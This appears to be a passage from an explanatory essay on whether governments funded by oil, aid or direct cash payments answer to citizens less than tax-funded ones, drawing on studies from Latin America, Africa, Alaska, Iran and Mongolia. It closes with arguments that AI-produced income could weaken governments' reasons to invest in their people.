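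The experiment randomized the description of the tax, not migration, so the differences between households could reflect who emigrates, where they go and who comes back. The sample was also better educated than the Mexican population. A clear purpose did not always raise support for the tax. Among households whose migrants had lived in the states with the least generous welfare for immigrants, support fell to 0.28 points below average when the money was for public security. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that migrants who live in fear of the police abroad pass that experience on to their families.

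## Are governments funded by oil or aid watched less closely than those funded by taxes?

Families who receive remittances mostly keep using public services, and some are more willing than other people to pay local taxes. Oil royalties and most foreign aid pose a different problem because they go to the government first. In experiments, people care nearly as much about misused oil or aid money as about misused taxes, contrary to the usual worry that they won't care what happens to money they never paid. Indifference is therefore probably not the main reason governments tend to achieve less with windfalls than with taxes.

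### The rentier state

The theory of the rentier state goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in the 1980s, mostly with Arab oil states in mind. Beblawi stressed that only a few people in such a state produce the income, while most only distribute or spend it. Luciani argued that people there have less reason to demand democracy, because they can gain more by getting closer to the ruler than by joining others to change the rules.

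Mahdavy also warned that a bureaucracy with its own source of income may turn into a rentier class. *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, by Sigman, Harris and colleagues, quotes this warning and gives an example from the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos took control of the agency that issued timber licenses and let only a hand-picked associate grant them.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money face less public pressure because they can tax less and hand out more, and that they can afford more soldiers and police. Oil can also make a country richer without moving many people into the schools and factory jobs that often lead them to demand political rights.

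### Does oil hinder democracy?

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed Ross's conclusion in 2011. Many oil states had autocratic rulers before anyone found oil there, so someone comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark may attribute much older differences to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over many decades, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

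Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and took most of the profit. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, they found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980.

This reply fits the rentier argument well, since that argument is about the money governments receive, not the oil in the ground. But many dictatorships without oil fell in the 1980s and 1990s, so the finding largely means that oil-rich autocrats survived a period in which others didn't. That suggests oil money helps autocrats stay in power, though it is much weaker evidence that oil money would turn a democracy such as Norway into an autocracy.

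### Missing money in Brazil

Studies that compare towns within one country avoid some of these problems. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) studies towns on the Brazilian coast. The law extends each town's borders out to sea and gives the town a share of the royalties from any oilfield inside them. The oil is offshore, so it should affect a town mainly through its budget. In the 25 towns that produced the most oil per person, royalties made up about 30% of municipal revenue in 2000.

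Caselli and Michaels compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. The oil areas reported spending much more on housing, roads, schools, health and payments to households. But surveys and administrative records showed little improvement in what residents received, and some services got slightly worse. Household income barely rose. Faster population growth does not explain this, because the oil areas did not grow faster than the others.

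Caselli and Michaels call the difference between reported spending and results "missing money". They think embezzlement is the most likely explanation, citing scandals involving mayors in several of the largest oil-producing towns. Their data can't show how much officials stole, because a town that pays a contractor twice the proper price for a road, or hires a hundred unnecessary clerks, would produce the same pattern.

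Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied a different windfall in Brazil. The federal government transfers more money to a town when its population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold can receive much more than an almost identical town just below it. Brollo and colleagues found that towns with larger transfers had more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. But Stephan Litschig, who used the same kind of threshold, found that larger transfers raised spending on education and improved schooling.

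### Taxes and royalties in Colombia

These Brazilian studies show what officials do with windfalls, but not whether they would have spent taxes better. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compared the two kinds of money in 969 Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011.

Martínez used an instrumental variable for each type of revenue. For property taxes, he used the timing of property reassessments by Colombia's national geography institute, which raise a town's property tax revenue by about 25%. The law requires a reassessment every five years, but towns waited more than eleven years on average, and the date depended mainly on the institute's schedule. For royalties, he used the world oil price, which no Colombian town can influence.

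An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, roughly $4 at the time, raised school enrollment by 1.4% and improved an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount in oil royalties had almost no effect on enrollment or water quality. Infant mortality didn't clearly respond to either kind of money. When oil prices peaked in 2008, the average oil town received about 100,000 pesos more per person than in 2005, almost a fifth of an average town's total revenue. Its schools and water still hadn't improved by 2011.

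The law should have given royalties the advantage in this comparison, because towns had to spend at least three quarters of them on education, health and water until they met national targets, but could spend almost all of their property tax as they liked. Reassessments also improved services in oil towns, so those towns were able to spend money well. Coal royalties did about as little good as oil royalties.

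Martínez also found that higher royalties made a national watchdog more likely to prosecute a mayor, find him guilty and remove him from office. This suggests that officials misuse royalties more than taxes, but royalties also come with more rules, so a mayor may break the law by spending them in a way that would be legal with tax money. The result may also mean that the national government watches royalties closely even if residents don't. Higher property tax revenue seemed to make prosecutions less likely, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

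Other studies broadly agree that locally raised revenue does more good. Martínez cites Lucie Gadenne, who found that Brazilian towns that joined a program to improve tax collection also improved their school buildings, while larger transfers had no such effect. In *The natural resource curse*, Ayala-García and Dall'erba found that royalties made Colombian towns less efficient at providing education and health care.

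There are exceptions. According to research that Martínez cites, extra income from hydroelectric power reduced the efficiency of public spending in Norwegian municipalities less than other extra revenue did. There is also evidence that a reform of how Colombia distributes royalties reduced poverty and improved health and schooling. So royalties can help people, and a government's competence and the way it distributes the money may matter as much as where the money came from.

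### A tax and a grant in the laboratory

One explanation for these results is loss aversion. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, turned this idea into a model. In simplified form, a citizen acts against officials when

$$b \times \Delta u > c$$

where $\Delta u$ is how much worse off she feels because officials took money, $b$ is how much satisfaction she gets from punishing them, and $c$ is the cost of doing so.

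Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 and pays 20 in tax, which could fund services worth 20 to her. Officials steal half of it, so she ends up with 90, which is 10 less than she earned. If losses feel twice as bad as missed gains, losing this 10 feels as bad as missing out on 20. If the 20 had come from oil instead, she would keep her 100 and receive services worth 10, so she would miss out on another 10 but lose nothing. With $b$ at 1 and $c$ at 15, she would complain about the stolen tax but not about the stolen oil money.

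Martin tested this in Kampala, Uganda, in 2012, with a game played for real coins. In the tax version, a Citizen earned ten coins and paid five in tax, which the researchers doubled and gave to a Leader. In the grant version, the Citizen earned five coins and paid no tax, and the Leader received ten coins from outside. In both versions, the Leader then decided how many of the ten coins to pass to the Citizen, who could pay one coin to make the Leader lose four. The Citizen had five coins at that point in either version, so taxpayers couldn't behave differently just because they were poorer.

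Citizens gained no money by punishing the Leader, but most did so if the Leader gave them too little. Citizens who had not paid tax demanded an average of 408 of the 1,000 shillings to refrain from punishing, and those who had paid tax demanded 460, so taxation made people about 13% more demanding. The effect was about 30% among people with the most real-life experience of paying taxes. But untaxed Citizens still demanded almost nine tenths as much as taxed ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are indifferent to windfalls.

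### Making a windfall feel like one's own

*Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people demand more when they feel that money is theirs, even if they never held it. The researchers ran versions of Martin's game with more than 1,000 Citizens in Kampala. In some sessions they said that the ten coins came from oil or aid. In others they also said that five of the coins were the Citizen's own share.

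| What made the money feel like the Citizen's own | Extra coins demanded, out of ten | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a tax (compared with a windfall) | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Hearing "your share" of oil money (compared with other oil money) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Hearing "your share" of aid (compared with other aid) | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Telling Citizens that part of the oil or aid money was theirs raised their demands about as much as taxing them did, but telling them that oil is meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect. People seem to respond much more to a specific claim about their own share than to a general claim about national wealth.

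In surveys in Ghana and Uganda, people were about as willing to sign a petition or text their member of parliament about aid money as about oil money, and naming taxes as the source made no clear difference. Nobody paid a tax as part of these surveys, so the extra demands people made when taxed in laboratory experiments may depend on handing over money, not just on hearing that the government has taxed somebody.

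Accountability is also much easier in a laboratory than in real life. The Citizen sees exactly how much the Leader has, and a punishment always works. A Ugandan farmer who suspects that officials are stealing oil money doesn't know exactly how much they have, and an attempt to punish them may fail.

### Outside the laboratory

The political scientist Laura Paler ran one of the first field experiments on this question, in a poor district of Indonesia. According to Alvarado and colleagues, when people had little information about how the government spent its money, those in her tax group were more willing than those in her windfall group to monitor the budget and punish the incumbent. Once people had this information, the two groups were equally willing to do both. Taxation didn't make people more likely to participate in politics or to feel that they had more power over the government.

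So people in the windfall group were ready to act on misuse when someone told them about it. Taxation may matter partly because it leads people to look for that information themselves.

Weigel's experiment with an actual property tax, across 356 neighborhoods in Kananga, Congo, had a larger effect on behavior. Only about 12% of owners paid in the taxed neighborhoods, compared with almost none elsewhere, but the share of people in the taxed neighborhoods who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Taking part typically cost a person about a day's household income, so the increase reflects more than stated intentions. Weigel attributes it mainly to what tax collection signaled about the state, rather than to the payments themselves.

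Residents get no such signal from oil money, because it reaches a town hall by bank transfer. In principle, telling them how much money had arrived could provide that signal instead. De la Cuesta and colleagues tried this in a survey of 2,514 people in Uganda. They told some people how much aid or oil money the government had received and what an equal share would be for their village and household, then asked them to plan how to spend the household's share. Afterwards the researchers offered everyone ways to act, such as contacting a national official or paying for a text message to get information about government spending.

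The analysis focused on household heads. The exercise made them feel more strongly that the money was theirs, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but it hardly changed what they did. A combined measure of their actions rose by 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, neither distinguishable from zero.

The experiment was probably too small to settle the matter. Among these household heads, each extra standard deviation of ownership was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more action. If ownership caused that whole difference, raising it by 0.3 standard deviations would increase action by about 0.06, which is less than the standard error of the estimates. The result is therefore compatible with a small effect of ownership, but probably not a large one.

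People who doubted they could influence politics became somewhat more active, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but this increase is only weakly significant and could easily be chance. More confident people became slightly less active. De la Cuesta and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern before they saw the data. They suggest that learning how much money the government had received may have discouraged some people.

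Alvarado and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Peru in 2024, with 1,950 people. They chose four districts where local taxes and mining fees brought in about the same amount, so they could truthfully tell people that a given sum came from either source. They also told some people why the money was theirs, either because villagers like them had paid it in taxes or because the mining fees compensate local people for what others extract from their land.

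People felt slightly more ownership of tax money than of mining money, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra explanation increased ownership only of tax money, by 0.15 points, which was barely distinguishable from chance. The explanation had this effect only among people who knew they paid at least two kinds of tax, and 42% of the control group said they had paid no tax in the past year.

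The explanation had no overall effect on how much accountability people wanted. People in the tax group who felt that the budget was theirs were 0.17 standard deviations more interested in monitoring it than the control group. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and these people were probably more interested in monitoring the budget in the first place. Alvarado and colleagues also offered to deliver a message to the mayor for a tenth of what people had earned for the survey. About 12% accepted, and the source of the budget's money made no difference.

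Surprisingly, people in the tax group used their messages to ask for more private benefits, such as help for their own family, while people in the mining group asked for more public ones. The comparison is based on only 65 messages, so it may not hold up. If it does, it would weaken the idea that windfalls lead citizens to demand favors, and suggest instead that officials turn windfalls into patronage.

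### Do officials care less about taxpayers when oil money arrives?

Sigman and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 civil servants in Ghana and Uganda. They told a randomly chosen group that the government's oil revenue was growing, then asked everyone whether they agreed with statements about serving taxpayers, spending money in areas that support the ruling party, and using state resources for private benefit.

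News of the oil money made no difference in Uganda. In Ghana, it made some officials less interested in responding to taxpayers, but no more accepting of political spending or private use. Most of these officials were badly paid and had no political connections. Sigman and colleagues think they became disheartened because they expected others to get the money. Mahdavy's worry was nearly the reverse, that officials would grow rich on rents.

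Few civil servants will tell an interviewer that they approve of theft, so these answers may understate the problem. Hearing about oil revenue once also differs from working for years in a ministry that no longer needs taxes. Still, the results suggest that learning oil money is coming doesn't by itself make ordinary officials corrupt, and that the people who control the money may matter more.

### How officials can misuse money that people care about

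If people care about windfalls, something else must allow officials to misuse them. Perhaps voters judge a government by what it delivers, without knowing how much it could have delivered. Brollo and colleagues base their model on a similar idea.

Suppose a town has a budget of 100, and the mayor provides services worth 90 and steals 10. Royalties then add 40 to the budget, but few residents know about it. The mayor now provides services worth 95 and steals 45. Voters see slightly better streets and reelect him. If the extra 40 had come from their property tax, they would have known to expect far more than 95.

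Residents often know very little about their town's budget. In a 2019 national survey in Peru by Alvarado and colleagues, more than 60% of people couldn't say which of four broad ranges it fell into. Of those who chose a range, 62% chose one too low. But about half of those who guessed how much mining money their district received guessed too high. People who overestimate this money might suspect theft even under an honest mayor, and someone who thinks all mayors steal has little reason to replace one with another.

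This may also explain why information closed the gap in Indonesia but changed little in Uganda and Peru. Paler told people in Indonesia how the government had spent its money, while people in Uganda and Peru mostly learned how much money there was. People can act more easily on learning that the mayor billed the town for a clinic that doesn't exist than on learning that the town received 2 million soles.

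People may also have less bargaining power over a government that relies little on their taxes. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes and the people who owe a fifth of those taxes stop paying, it loses 16% of its revenue. If it gets 10% from taxes, the same refusal costs it only 2%. Protests can still embarrass such a government, but refusing to pay taxes puts little pressure on its budget.

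Martin describes two episodes in Uganda that show this difference. In 2012, investigators found that almost $20 million in aid had vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office. Ugandan newspapers covered the scandal heavily, but there were no reports of protests. Foreign donors punished the government instead, cutting $300 million, almost 7% of its budget. In the town of Lira that same year, market vendors who paid fees to the town protested when it stopped collecting their garbage. They dumped buckets of it in front of city hall and threatened to do the same at council members' homes. The town soon resumed collection.

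Martin attributes this to taxation, since the vendors had paid for the service. But the vendors could also see the garbage, knew who was responsible for it, and worked next to each other, which made it easy to organize. People angry about the aid scandal had none of these advantages. The scandal also shows a problem particular to aid. Donors may watch the money more closely than anyone watches oil revenue, but their main punishment is to withdraw it, which can hurt the people the officials were robbing.

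The threat of withholding taxes doesn't easily explain the Colombian results. Property tax brought in about 21,000 pesos per person in the average town, about 4% of its total revenue of 540,000. If a fifth of owners had refused to pay, the town would have lost less than 1% of its revenue. Mayors there also can't run for reelection, so they weren't trying to win a second term. Martínez finds some sign that protests about public services became more likely when property tax revenue rose and less likely when royalties rose, but the difference is not statistically significant. His study is good evidence that towns spend their own taxes better than royalties, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

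Politicians can also influence how much people care. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil "my oil". His government has also abolished several direct taxes before elections, including a graduated tax that all adult men had to pay or risk jail. Some observers think Ugandans have demanded less from their government since the graduated tax ended, even though the government had collected it by force and never bargained over it.

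Windfalls can also reduce taxation without any such plan. Castaneda studied a change in Colombia's royalty law. Towns that lost royalties collected more tax, though not enough to make up for the loss. Towns that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income didn't change. Their residents paid less tax, which they may have welcomed, but got no extra services from the new money, and the town governments came to depend on them less. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023), a study of 1,078 Colombian municipalities, finds that resource-producing towns with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect taxes, so this decline in tax collection is not inevitable.

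## What happens to politics when the government pays citizens an income?

Officials can reduce or stop a government payment, but not the money a relative sends from abroad, and people who live on government payments have reason to remember that. A few governments have paid everyone a share of oil or mining revenue, and many have paid cash to poor families. Most of these payments were too small to live on, but the programs give some idea of how politics changes when the money comes from the state.

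A woman who receives such a payment might vote for the government that introduced it, out of gratitude or because she thinks it shows that the government cares about people like her. She might stop needing the local broker who used to get her medicine in return for her vote. She might also look harder at what officials do with the rest of the budget. But she could be delighted with the payment and never ask how officials spend the rest, so evidence for one of these effects is not necessarily evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way.

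### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents every year since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests a quarter of the state's oil royalties. The state constitution protects the fund's savings, but the legislature can spend the earnings. For decades, the state followed a formula, dividing half of the fund's average earnings over five years equally among residents, including children.

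Jay Hammond, the governor behind the dividend, had tried something similar as a local official in the fishing region of Bristol Bay. Hammond (2012), in *Diapering the Devil*, recalls that local residents kept only 3% of what fishing crews earned. He proposed taxing the catch, investing the money and giving residents shares in it, but voters rejected the tax twice. They accepted it only when he offered to abolish their property tax, and most of the revenue went to local government. Within a few years the borough had a high school, a sewer system, 21 full-time employees and a manager on $81,000 (Hammond had done the job part-time for $6,000). He would have preferred residents to get dividends and decide which services to pay for. He also thought people would insist on prudent investment if their dividends depended on it.

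He seems to have been right about the investments. Goldsmith (2010) argues in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* that the dividend instantly gave the fund a constituency, and that without one, interest groups could have spent the money on projects that earned nothing. Goldsmith contrasts this with Alberta's oil fund, where special interests controlled early investment policy. Alaska's fund held $83 billion by 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

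The dividend itself had less protection. In 2010 Goldsmith wrote that its only guarantee was its popularity, and that no legislator would suggest reducing it for fear of losing every later election. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment in 2016 to $1,022, about half the $2,052 that the formula implied. The next year the state's Supreme Court held that the legislature must approve money for the dividend each year, like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

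In 2018 Mike Dunleavy ran for governor on a promise of up to $6,700 per resident to make up for the cuts, and won. The Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?* reports that he then vetoed $444 million of state spending, backed down on some of it under threat of a recall vote, and agreed to a dividend of only $1,600. Robyn Sundlee, who wrote the article and had managed a Democratic legislator's campaign, argues that the dividend turned the race into a single-issue vote and that politicians can use such payments as an excuse to cut public services. One election can't prove this, especially since Walker had dropped out before the vote. But the Juneau Empire reported in 2024 that the size of the dividend had been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016.

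### Checks or schools

Alaska's Permanent Fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Chilkat Valley News, while oil supplies about a third of revenue. The state has no income tax or sales tax. A larger dividend therefore means less money for services, unless the state uses up its reserves or introduces a tax.

In 2026 the governor and the two chambers of the legislature proposed very different dividend amounts, as Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*.

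| Who proposed it | Payment per person | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Governor (following the old formula) | about $3,650 | $2.4 billion |
| House | $1,500 | $992 million |
| Senate | $1,000 | $674 million |

The governor's version would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion. Lawmakers settled on a $1,000 dividend plus a $200 energy payment, which nearly 600,000 residents were due to receive from October, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Lawmakers also added $144 million for education. In KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senator Bert Stedman asks whether people want a school for their children or large dividend checks.

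Economists quoted there compare a smaller dividend to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A dividend of $1,200 instead of $3,650 is $2,450 less per person, or $9,800 less for a family of four. That is about 25% of income for a family earning $40,000 and 5% for one earning $200,000.

Alaskans seem to react to a smaller check much as theories of loss aversion predict people react to a tax. In the Kampala experiments, people demanded more of an oil windfall when they were told that part of it was their own share, and Alaskans get that message every year with their dividend. So direct distribution, which means paying public revenue from a resource straight to citizens, can probably create the feeling of ownership that taxation is supposed to create.

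But people use that feeling mostly to defend the check. Everyone notices a $1,000 cut on the same day, while a school decays slowly, often in a village that most voters never visit. According to KMXT, journalists from ProPublica, KYUK and NPR found in 2025 that the state had badly underfunded maintenance at the schools it owns. Four decades of dividends had not prevented this. The dividend does make lawmakers defend their spending against an alternative that every voter understands. The Chilkat Valley News notes that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, which is responsive in a way, but probably not what Hammond intended.

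### Iran and Mongolia

Iran began paying its citizens an income to compensate them for higher prices. In December 2010 the government of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long kept far below cost, and paid each person 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. It deposited the first payments before prices rose but blocked withdrawals until the new prices took effect. People could see the money in their accounts, and there was little unrest.

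The government fixed the amount in rials, and prices kept rising. At inflation of 30% a year, which Iran exceeded in 2013, a fixed payment loses half its value in under three years. By late 2019 the 455,000 rials were worth about $4 at the free-market exchange rate. When President Hassan Rouhani's government asked richer Iranians in 2014 to give up the payment voluntarily, more than 90% of the population signed up to keep it. The payment was too popular to abolish openly, but inflation removed much of its value without any politician having to propose a cut or defend one in an election.

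It also stopped buying consent. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices by at least 50% and promised to pay the proceeds to about 60 million people. Mass protests still broke out, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The protests ended more because the government was willing to shoot than because of any payment.

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, parties outbid each other with promises of cash from mining revenue. The Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tögrög, and the ruling Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party promised 1.5 million, roughly $1,300. The two then governed together and paid the money in installments from 2010, at one stage 21,000 tögrög (about $17) a month. Mining revenue didn't cover the cost, so the government borrowed against future revenue. The party that had promised more lost the next election, in mid-2012. The universal payments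 ended just afterward, and a payment for children replaced them.

Mongolian voters could easily compare 1 million with 1.5 million. Judging whether the mines could pay for either would have been useful, but it was much harder.

### Do recipients reward the government?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from Uruguay, where a new left-wing government paid cash to the poorest households from 2005 to 2007. It scored applicant households on their circumstances and admitted those on one side of a cutoff. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) compared households close to the cutoff and found that beneficiaries were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the current government over the previous one.

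This support lasted after the payments ended, so it was probably not just fear of losing them. Manacorda and colleagues think poorly informed voters reasonably used the program to work out what kind of politicians they had. A government that helps the poor and wins their votes is being held accountable in the ordinary way. (The results come from interviews, though, and some people may have been polite about a government they hoped would pay them again.)

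The most debated case is Mexico, whose Progresa program paid poor rural families who sent their children to school and clinics. To evaluate the program, the government randomly chose which villages would start earlier. The political scientist Ana De La O used this random assignment to compare villages by how long they had received the money before the 2000 presidential election, and found that longer exposure raised both turnout and the ruling party's vote.

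Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, disagree. According to Nino Zarazua's (2018) summary of an earlier version of their work, De La O's results disappeared once they corrected coding errors and mistakes in matching the experimental villages to election data. They also doubted the effect on theoretical grounds. Progresa was programmatic, meaning that fixed rules rather than incumbents decided who got the money, so voters had little reason to credit one party. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, also find no electoral effect in 2000 or 2012, and a negative one in the close election of 2006. The null result looks more trustworthy, because De La O's finding appears to have depended on data errors.

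Brazil falls in between. Zucco (2010) found that cash transfers helped whichever president was in office, but did not help the president's party in other races or make people identify with it. He compares this to the way voters ordinarily reward a good economy. His result is plausible, but the study is observational, so it is weaker evidence than the cutoff in Uruguay.

Fixed rules for deciding who gets paid don't fully explain the differences, since Uruguay had them too. A more likely reason is that a new government had just created Uruguay's program, so people knew whom to credit.

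### Do payments free people from brokers?

In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people to apply for money to start small businesses. It chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups at random to receive grants worth nearly $400 per person. Four years later, the program had raised employment by 17% and earnings by 38%. But Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?*, found that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

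Blattman and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may have credited someone else for the grants, or picked up political views from other members of their group. They may also have become well enough off to stop trading their votes for small favors, as remittances seem to have allowed people in Mexican towns to do. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The last is plausible because the grant came only once, so the ruling party couldn't threaten to withdraw it.

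Research in Brazil tests the same idea with water instead of money. In drought-prone areas, a family without a reliable water supply may have to ask a politician for help when the rain fails. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) built water cisterns for a randomly chosen group of households. These households asked politicians for private benefits less often, especially if they had probably been trading votes for favors before. Good rainfall had a similar effect. Incumbent mayors, who usually have the most favors to hand out, also received fewer votes as people became less vulnerable.

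Like the Ugandan grant, a cistern is hard for a mayor to take back, though it isn't an income. A monthly payment through the mayor's office would also have helped families withstand drought, but it would have made them more vulnerable to pressure from the mayor.

Recipients can also become both grateful and more independent. Larreguy, Marshall and Trucco (2018) studied a Mexican federal program that, over 35 years, gave nearly 2.2 million urban households legal title to their land. A family without a title may depend on local politicians for help such as protection from eviction, and a title removes that need. Because local and federal officials sometimes came from the same party and sometimes from different ones, Larreguy and colleagues could separate a reward for the party behind the titles from a loss of control by the local incumbent, and they found both. A study that measured only recipients'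 votes for the incumbent could therefore find support rising, falling or staying the same, depending on who the incumbent was, even if every family had become more independent.

### Do recipients take more part in politics?

In a large experiment in the United States, non-profit organizations gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and colleagues, reports that the larger payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that gap would imply. Political preferences also stayed largely the same, though richer Americans tend to be more conservative on economic questions.

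This is good evidence that money by itself does not make adults more politically active, at least within three years. It also counts against the fear that a basic income would make people withdraw from politics. But the money came from private organizations for a fixed period, and no politician could raise it, cut it or campaign on it.

Larger Alaskan dividends seem to raise voter turnout. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size and found that a 10% larger check, about $190 more, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people. Checks arrive about a month before election day, and survey data suggest that larger ones make people less apathetic.

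The effect is surprisingly large. If it were linear, doubling the check would raise turnout by 14 points. Alaska also held only eleven elections for governor between 1982 and 2022, so a few unusual years could strongly affect the estimate. Still, an effect from $190 in Alaska and none from $36,000 in the experiment would make sense if people vote partly because the state is paying them, or because the election is about the size of the check. In the second case, higher turnout would mostly reflect how much people care about their own payment.

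Turnout in Alaska also appears to have jumped relative to other states in 1982, when the first $1,000 checks went out, with the largest increase among less educated people. But that year's ballot also included disputes over moving the state capital and over subsistence hunting and fishing, which would have brought people out anyway. An earlier oil-funded program paid $100 a month to people over 65 who had lived in Alaska for at least 25 years. People who got their first payment shortly before the 1976 election seem to have been less likely to vote than people approved shortly after it. That fits the rentier theory that people who live on handouts lose interest in politics, but the sample was small.

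Payments might also change politics through children. *Show Them the Money*, by Holbein, Akee and colleagues, studies a Cherokee community in North Carolina that began sharing casino profits with its members, about $4,000 a year each. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, from the same research, reports that children from initially poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, while their parents' voting did not change. A three-year experiment on adults would miss this effect, which would take a generation to appear. If officials had already stopped listening to citizens, it would come too late to prevent that.

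### A leash or a right

Suppose a woman gets $200 a month through the town hall and thinks that joining a protest carries a 5% chance of losing the money for a year. Her expected loss from protesting is $120, which may be enough to keep her at home. Suppose instead that the law requires the government to pay every adult the same amount. The government can still cut everyone's payment by $20 a month, but she loses the same $240 a year whether she protests or not. The threat of a cut therefore doesn't deter her from protesting, and an actual cut would give millions of other people the same grievance.

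So officials can use a payment to control individuals mainly when they can decide who gets it. Alaska's dividend has never worked that way, partly because of the courts. Hammond's original plan gave residents more for each year they had lived in the state, but it ended when a court ruled that it violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The legislature switched to equal payments, and since then politicians have had more reason to fear dividend recipients than recipients have had to fear politicians.

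Even when payments are equal and rules decide who qualifies, people still depend on whoever sets the amount, and that dependence can be frightening. In May 2013 hundreds of thousands of recipients of Brazil's main cash transfer program withdrew their money in one weekend after a false rumor that it was about to end. The program was almost ten years old, yet many recipients evidently didn't regard it as a right.

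Writing the amount into ordinary law gives it limited protection. Alaska's formula is still law, but legislators don't follow it. Iran kept paying the amount it had promised, but inflation eroded its value. Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as its first in 1982, which would be worth roughly $3,300 today. Sabbatini notes that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation.

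A constitutional guarantee of the payment would be stronger. The Juneau Empire reported that Alaska's House rejected one in 2024. Sundlee points out that a fixed formula could leave the state less able to adapt when oil revenue falls. It would also give the payment priority over schools, because lawmakers short of money would have to cut whatever the constitution didn't protect. The payment would become more of a right, but citizens would have to protect everything else through ordinary politics, without a payment at stake to motivate them.

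## How much of this evidence carries over to income produced by AI?

Most people who received cash from the state in Alaska, Iran and Mongolia kept working, and their governments still needed workers. The worry about AI concerns a country where most people live on payments of some kind because hardly anyone will pay for their work. Two texts from 2025 make the fullest case for this worry, and both draw on the history of oil states.

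### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue in three steps:

1. AI comes to do most of the work people are now paid for, at a lower price.
2. Income then goes mainly to the few who own the AI systems and what these need to run, such as chips, energy and land. Governments come to get most of their revenue from those owners.
3. Governments no longer earn a return on healthy, educated and free citizens, so they gradually stop investing in them.

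Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in large offices first. A firm whose AI system can do a junior analyst's work stops hiring juniors, then uses a recession as an excuse to lay some off. As the systems improve, managers go too, and firms that hesitate lose business to faster competitors. Drago and Laine accept that regulation and unions could slow this down, that some jobs depend on prestige or personal contact, and that robots lag behind software. On wages, they cite modeling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one scenario, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. In another, where some work is hard to automate, wages fall sharply but later recover.

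Drago and Laine say that if the budgets of countries with AI companies start to look more like those of oil states, the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so a budget like that shows that a government could neglect its citizens and still fund itself, not that it is neglecting them.

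Policy also affects how few owners there are. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool. He thinks that without competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI could produce inequality far greater than any people have experienced, and might not even produce rapid growth.

A government that helps train an accountant, for example, gets decades of income tax from her. If an AI system does the accounts and its owner pays the tax, training her costs as much as before but brings in nothing. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that this won't give the government a reason to fund schools. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay its citizens might also fall behind rivals that didn't. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, so oil states have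 some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run their armies and offices, but AI might eventually do that work.

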